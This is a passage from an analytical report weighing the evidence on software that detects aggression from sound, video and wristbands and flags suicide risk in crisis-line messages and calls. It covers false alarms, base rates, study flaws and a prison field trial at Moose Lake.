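The comparison between the two kinds of scream matters most because it tests whether the detector picks up aggression or just screaming. With so few clips, the 12-percentage-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The detector was somewhat better at telling aggressive screams from laughter, but it still responded to almost a third of the laughs.

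The detector also responded to normal speech 27 times, and every speaking voice that set it off belonged to a girl. Two girls triggered it regularly by laughing, singing or just talking. Women's voices tend to be about twice as high as men's, and high pitch is one factor that raises the score. The test included too few students to measure the gap between the sexes. Still, if a girl's ordinary voice sets off alarms, it will keep doing so all year, and staff may come to see her as a troublemaker.

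Sound Intelligence's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, objected that some screams had overloaded the microphone and distorted the recording. Kao and Gillum retested students in a larger space, where this was less likely, and many screams still failed to set off the alarm. Van der Vorst confirmed that the detector treats rough tones as aggressive. He said he "guarantees 100%" that it will sometimes misjudge innocent behaviour, but he was more worried about it missing violence. He also pointed out that 90% of sales were through Axis cameras, which ran newer versions of the software than Louroe's microphones, so the results may not apply to most of the devices in use.

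The test is stronger evidence of false alarms than of missed aggression, because the laughs and coughs were real but the screams were acted. A student pretending to be furious may not strain her voice as a furious person does, which may explain some of the 35 missed screams. Kao and Gillum tried to allow for this by having annotators pick out the screams that would make a reasonable school administrator investigate.

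### What tuning costs

Both companies prefer to tune the device over days or weeks at each customer's site. The detector used on the students' voices had recommended settings that nobody had adjusted for their schools, much like the Groningen system before tuning. After tuning, a buyer could reasonably expect fewer false alarms than Kao and Gillum found, although a device can be tuned too much.

The Valley Hospital in New Jersey spent three years and $22,000 on a pilot of aggression detectors. Patients' loud voices and slamming cash registers set off the detectors, so the hospital had their sensitivity lowered. The detectors then did not go off when an agitated man screamed and pounded on a desk. The situation escalated until six security officers responded. The security chief decided to phase the system out, although he thought it might work elsewhere.

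Other customers were happier with the software. An official at a Florida hospital told ProPublica that it had detected aggressive behaviour before staff could press a panic button. The security director of a South Carolina school district said it had detected aggression, though a loud birthday greeting had also set it off. None of these customers supplied a count of incidents caught and missed, so their accounts only illustrate what may happen.

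Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union drew the harshest conclusion, arguing in *Bogus "Aggression Detectors" Are Audio-Recording People In Public* (Stanley, 2019) that if faces do not reliably reveal emotions, there is no reason to expect voices to. That goes too far, because the experiments with actors showed that voices convey arousal fairly well. He also wrote that slamming lockers had set off aggression alarms in the tests, but ProPublica reported that the lockers set off a separate gunshot detector at a school in Nevada. His criticism applies better to the product's name than to the underlying science, because the software detects vocal strain, which is a poor guide to whether someone is aggressive.

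### Adding pictures and words

A cheering student and a furious one can both have high, rough voices, so developers have tried to tell them apart by adding video or analysing what people say.

Well before the current models, Dutch researchers showed how much can be missed when aggression is judged from sound or picture alone. In *Aggression Detection in Speech Using Sensor and Semantic Information*, semi-professional actors performed 21 scenes of trouble on trains, including harassment, theft and a fight over a public phone. Two experts rated the aggression from sound alone, picture alone, and both together. In 46% of the material, the combined rating differed from at least one of the single-channel ratings, most often because of the meaning of the scene. Adding keywords such as "leave me alone" to the tone of voice raised detection accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the researchers had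 transcribed the speech by hand, which a live system cannot do.

Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology, reports that one of the resulting audio and video systems agreed with human raters about 70% of the time. It typically missed incidents that depend on social rules, such as a passenger putting his feet up on a train. *Multi-modal human aggression detection* (Kooij, Liem and colleagues, 2016) describes CASSANDRA, a system that combined the sounds of screams and kicked objects with the movement of people's limbs. Its developers tested it at a real train station, where the noise was realistic, but professional actors simulated the anger.

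More recent work uses footage of real violence. Senadeera, Kollias and Slabaugh (2026), in *AViS-Mamba*, compared models on two collections of clips. NTU-CCTV contains surveillance and mobile phone footage, and DVD contains a more varied mixture of real-world and media footage. The sensitivities and false positive rates below follow from the accuracy figures, F1 scores and clip counts that they published. (An F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into a single number between 0 and 1.)

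| Collection | Best model using | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-CCTV | Sound only | 73% | 69% | 25% |
| NTU-CCTV | Picture only | 84% | 82% | 15% |
| NTU-CCTV | Both | 89% | 84% | 8% |
| DVD | Sound only | 63% | 60% | 35% |
| DVD | Picture only | 72% | 74% | 30% |
| DVD | Both | 76% | 73% | 22% |

Sound alone performed badly, scoring 63% on DVD, where labelling every clip non-violent would have scored 55%. The combined model had far fewer false alarms than the best picture-only model but caught about the same share of the violence. Sound may therefore be more useful for ruling out an apparent fight than for finding one, although the models also differ in other ways. The researchers had removed clips with missing, nearly silent or dubbed sound, which made the task easier than it would be with a broken microphone.

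Even an 8% false positive rate is high for continuous monitoring. If one clip in a thousand showed violence, about 1% of the combined model's alerts would be correct.

Without any training for the task, general-purpose multimodal models now do much better on some material than earlier systems that could not interpret a quarrel about a train seat. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) gave 799 clips to a model that processes pictures and sound together, and asked whether a security operator would need to look at each one. Its F1 score was 0.968, which means about 32 mistakes. A text-only model did equally well from written descriptions of the pictures, sounds and speech.

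But 499 of the 799 clips were violent, and most came from films, whose directors want the audience to notice the violence. If half of the 32 mistakes were false alarms, the false positive rate was about 5%. If only one clip in a thousand were violent, precision would again fall to about 2%.

Sound was less useful to the software than to people. Two annotators relied on sound or speech in 86% and 94% of the clips they thought an operator should see, but removing sound events from the text model's descriptions lowered its F1 score by only 0.012. One reason is that the sound-labeling program recognized gunshots much better than the sounds of fights or abuse. In clips where an annotator had relied on sound, the program detected a relevant noise in 76% of shootings but only 25% of fights and 11% of scenes of abuse. Prisons need to detect fights and abuse much more often than shootings.

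Analysing words creates its own errors. Mokhtari and colleagues first defined threats to include orders, and the model marked 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands. After they limited the definition to threats of violence, 129 remained. The first definition would have been useless in a prison, where officers give orders all day.

Such a model may be most promising as a second check on a microphone's alerts. If it had reviewed the 1,400 untuned detections from Groningen with a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would have passed about 40 of the 41 aggressive sounds and 68 of the 1,359 false detections. Precision would have risen from 3% to 37% without any tuning to that street. Real footage is darker and duller than film, so the true precision would probably be lower. Where cameras are restricted, as in the washrooms at Moose Lake, the model would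 have to work from sound alone.

A detector may also fail on a new camera. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested systems that learn what is normal in one place and flag anything unusual. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless moment, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The systems averaged 0.704 on the video collection they had learned from and 0.499 on others. Many of the "incidents" were bicycles or carts on a footpath, so the study did not directly test aggression detection. A general-purpose model that has not been fitted to one place may also do better. Even so, a prison has good reason to ask for results from its own corridors.

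### Predicting aggression from a wristband

A wristband might give a warning while a person is still quiet, whereas a microphone can only react once somebody has raised their voice. Much of the research involves autistic children and teenagers, many of whom cannot easily say that they are becoming distressed. A few minutes' notice could let staff drop a demand or offer help before a child gets hurt.

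In an influential early study from 2019, Matthew Goodwin and colleagues had 20 autistic patients aged 6 to 17, all in one psychiatric unit, wear a wristband that recorded pulse, sweating and movement. Models used three minutes of these signals to predict whether the patient would attack someone in the next minute. The AUC was 0.71 for one model shared by all the patients and 0.84 for separate models fitted to each patient.

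*Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (Romani, D'Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in how the shared model was tested. Data from the same child could appear in both the training set and the test set, so the model could learn to recognise a child who often hits people, perhaps from the way he moves, instead of the signs that any child is about to hit someone. A later analysis of the same 20 patients reported an AUC of 0.98, which Romani and colleagues attribute to even more overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data.

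The largest study, *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023), collected 497 hours of recordings from 70 autistic patients in four hospitals. Research staff watched the patients and noted when each of 6,665 episodes began and ended. About 60% were self-injury, 31% were tantrums or meltdowns, and only 9% were aggression towards others. Every 15 seconds, the models estimated whether an episode would occur in the next one to three minutes.

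The main result was an AUC of 0.80 for the three-minute window. For that test, the model trained on the first 80% of each session and predicted the rest, so it had already learned from every patient. When the researchers tested on patients excluded from training, the same type of model scored 0.77 and the best model scored 0.82, so the prediction appeared to work for new people.

However, the models depended largely on aggression that staff had observed and recorded on a phone, and on the time since the last episode. Romani and colleagues report that without this information, performance on new patients fell from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than chance. The episodes came every four and a half minutes on average and often lasted only seconds, so a nurse who had just seen a child bang his head could have predicted without a wristband that he was quite likely to do it again.

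The patients' signals may still have added something, since Imbiriba and colleagues found that vigorous episodes were easier to predict than mild ones. But some of the apparent predictive accuracy came from moments when an episode was already under way. When the researchers removed those moments and measured time from the end of the previous episode, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.73. For aggression towards others, which a prison would care about most, the AUC on new patients was 0.72 at best over three minutes, even with the staff's observations included.

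The models predict that an episode will start at some point within the next three minutes, which could mean in two seconds, so the phrase "three minutes before" also overstates the warning they give. A model that makes a prediction every 15 seconds makes 240 an hour. At a false positive rate of 5%, that would be 12 false alerts an hour for each patient, unless the software merged them. Imbiriba and colleagues left the choice of threshold to future work with clinicians and caregivers.

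Romani and colleagues reviewed 13 wearable studies and found only five that built predictive models, three of which used data from the same 20 patients. They did not count two of the studies in the table, because Romanowicz and colleagues studied a psychiatric ward and de Looff and colleagues studied adults.

| Study | Participants | Time before the behaviour | Result | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
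| Goodwin and colleagues | 20 autistic inpatients | Up to 1 minute | AUC 0.71 for the shared model | No |
| Imbiriba and colleagues | 70 autistic inpatients | Up to 3 minutes | AUC 0.82 with staff observations, 0.56 without | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 autistic children | 90 seconds | 82% accuracy | Yes, but with doubts about the method |
| Romanowicz and colleagues | 10 child inpatients | Up to 30 seconds | 81% accuracy, 7.2% false positive rate | Not counted as a predictive model |
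| De Looff and colleagues | 36 adults | About 20 minutes | Sweating increased before aggression | No predictive model |

The smallest studies tend to report the highest accuracy. Zheng and colleagues reached 98.5% with models fitted to individual children, and *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* mentions a study of five children that reached 99%. Such high figures from so few children more likely reflect how the researchers split their data than an ability to predict violence.

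A warning 20 minutes ahead would give staff time to intervene, but the pattern de Looff and colleagues reported is an average found by looking back from 101 aggressive acts. To use it as a warning, staff would need to know how often sweating increases in the same way and no aggression follows.

All these results also come from people who could tolerate the device. Eight of the 86 patients enrolled in the study by Imbiriba and colleagues could not, mostly because of sensitivity to touch or general non-compliance. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* describes a flexible programme that used sensory practices and rewards to get 77 young inpatients used to the band. Jail staff are unlikely to have time for that with a new arrival in withdrawal, and a struggle over the band could cause the agitation the band is meant to detect.

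Imbiriba and colleagues excluded prisoners, and the 13 studies in the review took place in clinics, psychiatric units and homes. None of this research estimates how well a wristband would predict violence in a jail, where assaults happen far less often than every few minutes and no researcher is present to record each person's most recent one.

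## How accurately software finds suicide risk in messages and calls

In 2020, America's National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of the people who contacted it by online chat and 56% of those who texted, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). If a crisis line answers people in order of arrival, someone who has just taken an overdose may wait behind people with less urgent problems. A classifier can score the opening messages for suicide risk and move that person up the queue. It can also score later messages during the conversation and warn the counsellor or a supervisor.

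These two uses need separate tests because the software has less to work with when a person is still in the queue and has sent only a few lines. Halfway through a conversation, the counsellor has usually asked about suicidal thoughts and plans, and the software can use the answers.

Even rough sorting can shorten the wait for texters at imminent risk. Suppose 100 texters are waiting, two of them at imminent risk, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 86% and a false positive rate of 7%. It would move about nine texters to the front. A texter at imminent risk who is moved up would wait behind about four others instead of about 50, but one the classifier misses may drop back by as many as nine places.

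### From keyword lists to language models

Crisis Text Line's original list of 50 words missed urgent messages as well as raising false alarms. "I am walking towards the bridge" contained none of the words, so it did not trigger an alert. Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a classifier based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a phrase is associated with an outcome:

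PMI = log [P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk))]

If a phrase appears in 1% of all conversations and 5% of high-risk ones, the ratio in the brackets is 5 and the phrase counts towards high risk. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the phrase carries no information. The service learned these associations from the first few messages of texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk. The new classifier flagged a texter who felt like "driving off the bridge" and no longer flagged one whose friend had died by suicide.

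A later version used several neural networks. Crisis Text Line reported that this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and that the service could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) worked with Sahar, an Israeli chat service, to compare several methods on the same 17,654 chats. Volunteers had labelled about one in six of the chats as suicidal.

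| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases linked to risk factors, with a trained classifier | 55% | 67% | 0.77 |
| Earlier language model | 60% | 71% | 0.91 |
| New language model, also trained with the phrase list | 78% | 69% | 0.92 |

The new model detected many more suicidal chats than the earlier one, but the two had almost the same AUC, so they ranked chats by risk about equally well. Some of the gain probably came from a lower threshold, since the false positive rate also rose, from about 5% to 7.5%.

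### Why 90% accuracy can be a poor result

Crisis Text Line tested its first trained classifier on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported a "remarkable accuracy of 90.2%". It did not publish how many texters were at imminent risk, and the accuracy figure means very little without that number.

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) report in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* that counsellors on SafeUT, a crisis app serving Utah, Idaho and Nevada, made an emergency referral in 1.95% of conversations. As a rough guide, if the same share of Crisis Text Line's texters were at imminent risk, software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

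At that base rate, about 880 of the 45,000 conversations would be imminent-risk cases. With an accuracy of 90.2%, the classifier would have made about 4,400 mistakes. At most 880 of those could be missed cases, so at least 3,500 would be false alarms. Even if the classifier had caught every imminent case, its precision would have been at most 17%.

The service also reported that the new classifier raised 52% fewer false alarms and had a 13% lower miss rate than the keyword list, which was a crude method. If the list had missed 30 of every 100 imminent cases, the classifier would still have missed about 26.

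### CMD-1

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, published much fuller figures for its Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1). Cerebral is not a crisis line, so its patients message their clinicians about appointments and prescriptions as well as emergencies.

The system first selects messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". A logistic regression model then scores these messages based on their words and short phrases. Every ten minutes, a script posts the high-scoring messages to a chat channel, where crisis specialists mark whether each one was flagged appropriately.

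To choose the threshold for flagging a message, Cerebral asked clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. They settled on 20. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a message is better when its probability p of being a crisis satisfies 20p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Cerebral used a lower threshold of 1%. In Kannan (2024), *Using natural language processing to detect mental health crises*, Swaminathan argues that a model's users should choose this cutoff, rather than its builders.

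In October 2022, Cerebral's patients sent 102,471 messages. The keyword filter passed 9,795, including 529 crisis messages. The model flagged 516 of those 529 (a sensitivity of 97%) and about 280 harmless messages (a false positive rate of 3%). Specialists had roughly 26 alerts a day to check, and about 65% were correct, which is impressive given that only about 0.5% of all messages were crises.

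The 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity that Kannan quotes cover only messages that passed the filter. Swaminathan and colleagues write that the filter excluded four crises, but a table in their paper lists 28. If the table is right, the whole system caught about 93% of crises. Its false positive rate across all messages was only about 0.3%, because the filter excluded so many harmless ones.

The software may have missed more crisis messages than the study counted, because the researchers treated an unflagged message as harmless unless someone at Cerebral had passed it to the crisis team. They expected this to work well because company policy required staff to pass on crisis messages, but a message that both the software and the staff overlooked would be counted as correctly left unflagged. The "crisis" label also covered threats to others, domestic violence, self-injury without suicidal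 intent, and ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

An earlier test shows how much depends on the harmless messages in the sample. On 481 messages from the previous year, the model had a sensitivity of 99% but a false positive rate of 88%. To collect enough crises, the researchers had gathered many messages sent in the week before a known crisis. Even the harmless ones were often bleak, and so harder to dismiss than a thank-you note. (The researchers also retrained the model before October, so the sample may not explain the whole difference.)

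Kannan reports that CMD-1 cut response times from over 10 hours to 10 minutes, but the paper gives the earlier figure as over nine hours. That figure is an average for chat messages, which a few very long waits can inflate, whereas the later figures are daily medians of 8 to 13 minutes for flagged messages. Response time was also measured only until a specialist marked the alert, which may have been before anyone replied to the patient. Specialists usually did this within a minute of the alert, so most of the remaining delay came before the message reached them. A large improvement seems likely, but its size can't be calculated from these figures.

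### Classifiers that use whole conversations

Broadbent and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,992 SafeUT conversations, including the counsellors' messages. Such a model could prompt a busy counsellor or help a supervisor find conversations to review, but it cannot rank people waiting in a queue, because most of the conversation has not happened yet.

In *Detecting suicide risk using knowledge-aware natural language processing and counseling service data*, Hong Kong researchers Xu, Xu and colleagues (2021) added to their software a map of concepts drawn up by mental health experts. Broadbent and colleagues object that such a map is necessarily incomplete and would need rebuilding for another language or culture.

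Some false positive rates and the share of crises in the Hong Kong data are not published and were calculated from the other figures. The last column shows the precision each model would have if only 2% of conversations were positive and its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

| Study | Positive cases | Share positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Precision at 2% |
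|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Crises | 11% | 87.0% | 6% | 64.9% | 23% |
| Broadbent and colleagues | Moderate risk or higher | 15% | 62.0% | 7% | 59.5% | 15% |
| Grimland and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts | 17.5% | 78.3% | 7.5% | 68.9% | 18% |

A precision of 60% to 70% therefore depends on a fairly broad definition of risk. The few people in immediate danger may be easier to recognise, because some of them state a plan, but these three tests cannot show whether they are.

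Broadbent and colleagues also had four reviewers reread the conversations where the model and the counsellors disagreed. Of the 33 false positives, 20 (60.6%) included discussion of suicidality. The reviewers agreed with the model that 15 of the 32 apparent misses were lower risk. The paper's figures for how many false positives were really higher risk are inconsistent, with 13 in the table and about 20 implied in the text.

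Even with the lower number, counting those 13 as correct would raise the model's precision from about 60% to about 75%. But the review could only improve the model's score, because it covered only cases where the model and the counsellor disagreed and would have missed any mistakes they shared.

A German study, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025), used better labels but a less realistic sample. Three trained experts rated 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a text service for young people. The classifier sorted the sessions into three groups with 79% accuracy and separated non-suicidal sessions from the others almost perfectly. It found 72% of the sessions in the most serious group, in which people mentioned methods, intent or an attempt, and 69% of the sessions it placed in that group belonged there.

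Thomas and colleagues removed control sessions that showed suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, as well as sessions too short to assess. They also duplicated cases from the rarer groups to balance the test set. A live service would have to handle the unclear and very short conversations, and far fewer of its conversations would be serious. The researchers say the model's probabilities need recalibrating before anyone uses it in practice.

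### What the labels record

Most of these studies measure how well the software agrees with a counsellor. That is useful for prioritising the people a counsellor would want to see first, but counsellors also make mistakes. Broadbent and colleagues cite a study in which counsellors did not assess suicide risk in more than half of telephone crisis calls. A counsellor with several conversations open may also forget to record a risk.

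Sahar had three psychologists relabel 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, to check those labels. Agreement was reasonably good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.731, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. However, the psychologists also worked from transcripts, so the same words could have misled them and the volunteers.

Other studies label conversations by whether staff decided to call for outside help. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, compared 312 chats on the Sahar crisis hotline in which staff had involved the police or a child protection bureau with 2,997 other suicidal chats. Their model counted phrases linked to theories of suicide. Its AUC was 0.69, its precision 47% and its sensitivity 49%, so it missed about half of the cases that staff had considered most urgent.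 A stronger language model might do better.

The best predictor was language about a specific plan and an intention to carry it out. Volunteers escalate a chat largely because someone has stated such a plan, so the model may mainly reflect how Sahar makes its decisions rather than what predicts suicide.

Whether emergency services are called also depends on how the conversation goes. According to *Text Psychometrics*, which uses Crisis Text Line data, a supervisor considers whether the texter is in immediate danger and unable to make a safety plan or calm down. Suppose two texters have the same pills beside them. One agrees to give them to a flatmate and the other stops replying. Emergency services are likely to be called only for the second texter, who would then get the highest-risk label, although both were in similar danger when they joined the queue.

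The study compared 206 such emergencies with 2,152 texters who had suicidal desires but no plan, means or timeframe. It left out people in between, such as those with a plan but no timeframe, who are likely to be the hardest to classify.

*Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to check predictions against later suicidal acts. It used calls to a Beijing hotline from 2015 to 2017. Staff had phoned the callers again over the following three months (12 months elsewhere in the paper) and asked whether they had attempted suicide. One language model summarised the transcripts, which averaged about an hour of speech, and GPT-4 predicted the outcome from the summaries.

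| Method | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' 12-factor scale | 60% | 59% | 41% |
| Best voice models | 85% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-4 with a few examples | 90% | 38% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and the scale combined | 87% | 27% | 68% |

The scale did no better than chance, which is worrying if operators rely on it. But operators gave more help to callers at imminent risk, such as a safety plan or a call to family. That help may have made some correct warnings look false. GPT-4 analysed the same calls, so its score could have been affected too.

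The test also covered only 46 callers. The percentages for the scale and the combined method work out only for a total of 37, so the rows do not all describe the same people. Twenty of the 46 had gone on to a suicidal act, a far higher share than would normally be expected among hotline callers. If 2% of callers did so, GPT-4's precision would be about 5%.

Later suicide attempts are the right test for software that claims to predict attempts. For ordering a queue of messages or calls, a careful independent rating of present danger may be better than even an accurate record of later attempts, because someone who is desperate tonight needs an answer tonight, even if they would recover without help.

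### Listening to the caller's voice

Suicidal speech may need a different detector from angry speech. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* investigates whether machine learning can identify suicide risk from features of a caller's voice, and cites earlier work in which suicidal people's speech became "hollow and toneless". A microphone designed to pick up high, strained voices could easily miss such speech.

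In an Australian study, *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022) divided 281 calls into 40-millisecond segments. A ten-minute call contains 15,000 segments, but they all come from one person on one phone, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Fifteen of the calls came from an emergency service and the rest from a counselling line. If most of the emergency calls were in the imminent-risk group, a model could learn the sound of the emergency line rather than signs of danger.

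The study also compared callers who had intent, a plan and the means with callers who had none of these. Like the Crisis Text Line data, this comparison leaves out the intermediate cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

In Beijing, the five voice models flagged 85% to 95% of the callers who later attempted suicide, but also 46% to 69% of those who did not. The models may have used words as well as tone, because Chen and colleagues processed the audio with Whisper, a speech recognition system trained to turn speech into text, and its output contains information about both. Testing the models on speech with the words made unintelligible would show how much the voice itself contributes.

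### Differences by language, dialect and age

Most of this research uses English, and the evidence on other languages suggests that a service cannot simply install a general-purpose model. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, studied Lebanon's national lifeline, whose callers speak Levantine Arabic, a dialect that differs from standard written Arabic. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so that no recordings left the building. The researchers compared models on the Arabic transcripts and on English machine translations. The final test used 60 calls. Operators had rated 18 of them high-risk because the caller mentioned a method, an intention to act or a plan.

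| Model and language | High-risk calls found (of 18) | False alarms (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-centred model, no extra training | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic-centred model, trained on helpline calls | 12 | 3 |
| General model on English translation, no extra training | 11 | 6 |
| General model on English translation, trained on helpline calls | 16 | 6 |

The untrained Arabic-centred model found nobody, yet its accuracy was 70%, simply because 42 of the 60 calls were not high-risk.

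Translating the calls into English worked surprisingly well, given that translation adds errors to those already in the transcript. Part of the difference in the table could come from using different models for the two languages. But the same general model, trained separately on each version, found 10 of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic and 16 in English, probably because it had seen far more English during its original training. With only 18 high-risk calls, the uncertainty is large, and the plausible range for the best English result is 67% to 97%.

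The best models also distinguished high-risk calls from the rest better than they distinguished calls from people with milder suicidal thoughts. People tend to state a plan directly, whereas milder thoughts sound much like general distress. Ma and colleagues state that their labels are operators' judgements and that nobody observed suicidal behaviour. Their study does not show how the models would handle other Arabic dialects. Sahar, which answers in both Hebrew and Arabic, could help to fill that gap, but Ma and colleagues note that its published analysis of differences by sex and age, *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025), used only the Hebrew chats.

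There is less evidence on age. CMD-1's sensitivity was about 98% both for patients aged 18 to 21 and for all patients, but the younger group sent only about 40 crisis messages. Cerebral had no patients under 18, and teenagers may express risk differently. In Beijing, both the operator and the language model underestimated the risk to a 13-year-old girl who never stated an intention to kill herself. *In their own words* examined what adolescents typed on their phones before suicide-related hospital stays. It reports that software worked well on explicit warning signs in single entries but could not recognise risks that emerged across many entries, such as a conflict with friends.

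Newer models can process much longer texts, which should help with this problem, but published tests have not kept up with them. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested language models on more than 2,000 crisis-related inputs and found that all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, an older model, identified more suicide plans than clinicians did (sensitivity of 62% against 53%) but raised more false alarms (precision of 60% against 70%).

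The researchers' own test used 100 krisenchat transcripts, all from female users, who made more than 85% of contacts. That restriction is sensible for a small study, but the service can't tell from this test how well the model works for boys.

### Rating the counsellors

Software can also score the person answering. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) tried to predict from the first 80% of a text conversation whether it would turn out well. A model using the counsellors' language reached an AUC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. That is far too weak for judging a counsellor on one conversation, especially since the outcome also depends on what has happened to the texter.

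*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) follows crisis counsellors over their careers. A language model rated how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5, based on its last six turns. To check the ratings, the researchers searched for standard phrases that counsellors use when a texter has apparently stopped replying, such as "haven't heard from you". The model gave 94% of the conversations with these phrases a score of 3 or less, and the correlation between the scores and their presence was 0.47.

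Some of that agreement is built in, because the standard phrases will often appear in the six turns that the model rates. A texter may also stop replying because their phone has died or they have fallen asleep. In a second check, human annotators chose the better ending from pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, which left out the close cases.

Such scores may still show trends over hundreds of conversations, where bad luck partly averages out. For feedback on a single conversation, it would be easier to check whether the counsellor asked about suicide, which a supervisor can confirm from the transcript in a minute. The study of telephone calls that Broadbent and colleagues cite suggests that counsellors often don't ask.

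## Field trials with a comparison group

Even an accurate alert may not make anyone safer. A fight can end before an officer reaches it, and two men whom an officer has separated may fight again the next week. Accuracy tests cannot detect these failures because they don't measure what happens after the alert.

Comparing a prison before and after installation can also mislead. Prisons tend to install such equipment where trouble is worst, and a unit that has just had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, even without microphones. At Moose Lake, researchers and prison staff deliberately chose the housing unit with the highest rate of infractions. A similar unit without the equipment gives some idea of what would have happened anyway.

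### The evaluation at Moose Lake

The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, set out to evaluate camera upgrades in two Minnesota prisons, Moose Lake and Stillwater. Within a month of the upgrade at Stillwater, a serious incident led to a lockdown of several months. Misconduct fell there, but Peterson and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras rather than the lockdown, so they dropped Stillwater from the misconduct analysis. This left one unit of 118 people at Moose Lake.

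Staff there replaced the unit's 33 old cameras in September 2017. In May 2018 they added 22 more in places the old ones had missed, including hallways, dormitory rooms and washrooms, where a blackout function protected privacy. The microphones in the washrooms and showers were in addition to these cameras.

The 184 alerts logged between late February and July 2019 averaged little more than one a day, so officers were not overwhelmed. More than 97% were what the researchers call nuisance alerts, set off by loud conversation or other harmless sounds. The rest, five at most, had no audible cause. None of the alerts came from a fight, but the true precision could still be as high as about 1.6%, or one fight in every 60 alerts.

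The log also leaves out any fights the microphones missed. If fights had already moved to the janitors' closets, there may have been few left in the washrooms to detect. The log is therefore consistent with either a detector that cannot recognise a fight or one that prisoners had learned to avoid.

Officers would also have had trouble using a correct alert. The alert covered some camera views, and officers could not replay recordings without asking a supervisor or watch commander, so an officer who looked up ten seconds late had no quick way to see who had hit whom. Staff had little formal training on the new system and mostly learned it on the job.

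Peterson and colleagues used records from January 2015 to December 2019 to find out whether the upgrades reduced misconduct. They fitted three separate lines to the unit's monthly incidents: one for the period before the first upgrade, one for the period between the upgrades and one for the period after the second. A jump from one line to the next, or a change in slope, could be an effect of the new equipment, provided that a comparison unit did not change in the same way.

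The researchers compared the upgraded unit at Moose Lake with two others. The first was in the same prison and had a similar population and a mirrored floor plan. The second was synthetic, a weighted mixture of housing units from two other medium-security prisons. They chose the weights so that its record before the upgrades resembled that of the Moose Lake unit, which averaged 15.7 incidents a month. The table gives the estimates for the second upgrade, with 95% confidence intervals.

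| Change after the second upgrade | Compared with the mirror-image unit | Compared with the synthetic unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a month, immediate change | −3.4 (−15.5 to 8.7) | −12.1 (−18.4 to −5.8) |
| Incidents a month, change in trend | 0.35 (−1.74 to 2.43) | 0.76 (−0.52 to 2.04) |
| Guilty findings a month, immediate change | 1.1 (−0.8 to 3.0) | 3.8 (1.9 to 5.7) |
| Guilty findings a month, change in trend | 0.48 (0.06 to 0.91) | 0.55 (0.13 to 0.98) |

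Incidents fell immediately by about three-quarters of the usual monthly total relative to the synthetic unit. Relative to the mirror-image unit, the plausible effects range from eliminating almost all misconduct to increasing it by more than half, so we can learn very little from this comparison.

There are reasons to doubt the larger result. The drop is measured against a line fitted to only eight months of data, from a unit whose monthly count had varied between 2 and 33. Comparison with the synthetic unit would also not correct for anything that affected only Moose Lake, such as a change in how its officers wrote up incidents. Staff also reported that the upgrades had not reduced misconduct overall.

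Peterson and colleagues are more confident that the new cameras helped investigators, because guilty findings rose even after they adjusted for the number of incidents. But about 93% of incidents had ended in a guilty finding before any upgrade, which left little room for improvement. The change in trend is also measured from the months after the first upgrade, when the unit's guilty findings had been falling behind those of the comparison units by an extra 0.37 a month in one model and 0.60 in the other. The two changes in trend nearly cancel out when measured from the years before either upgrade. Clearer pictures may well have helped investigators, as staff said they did, but these figures are weak evidence of that.

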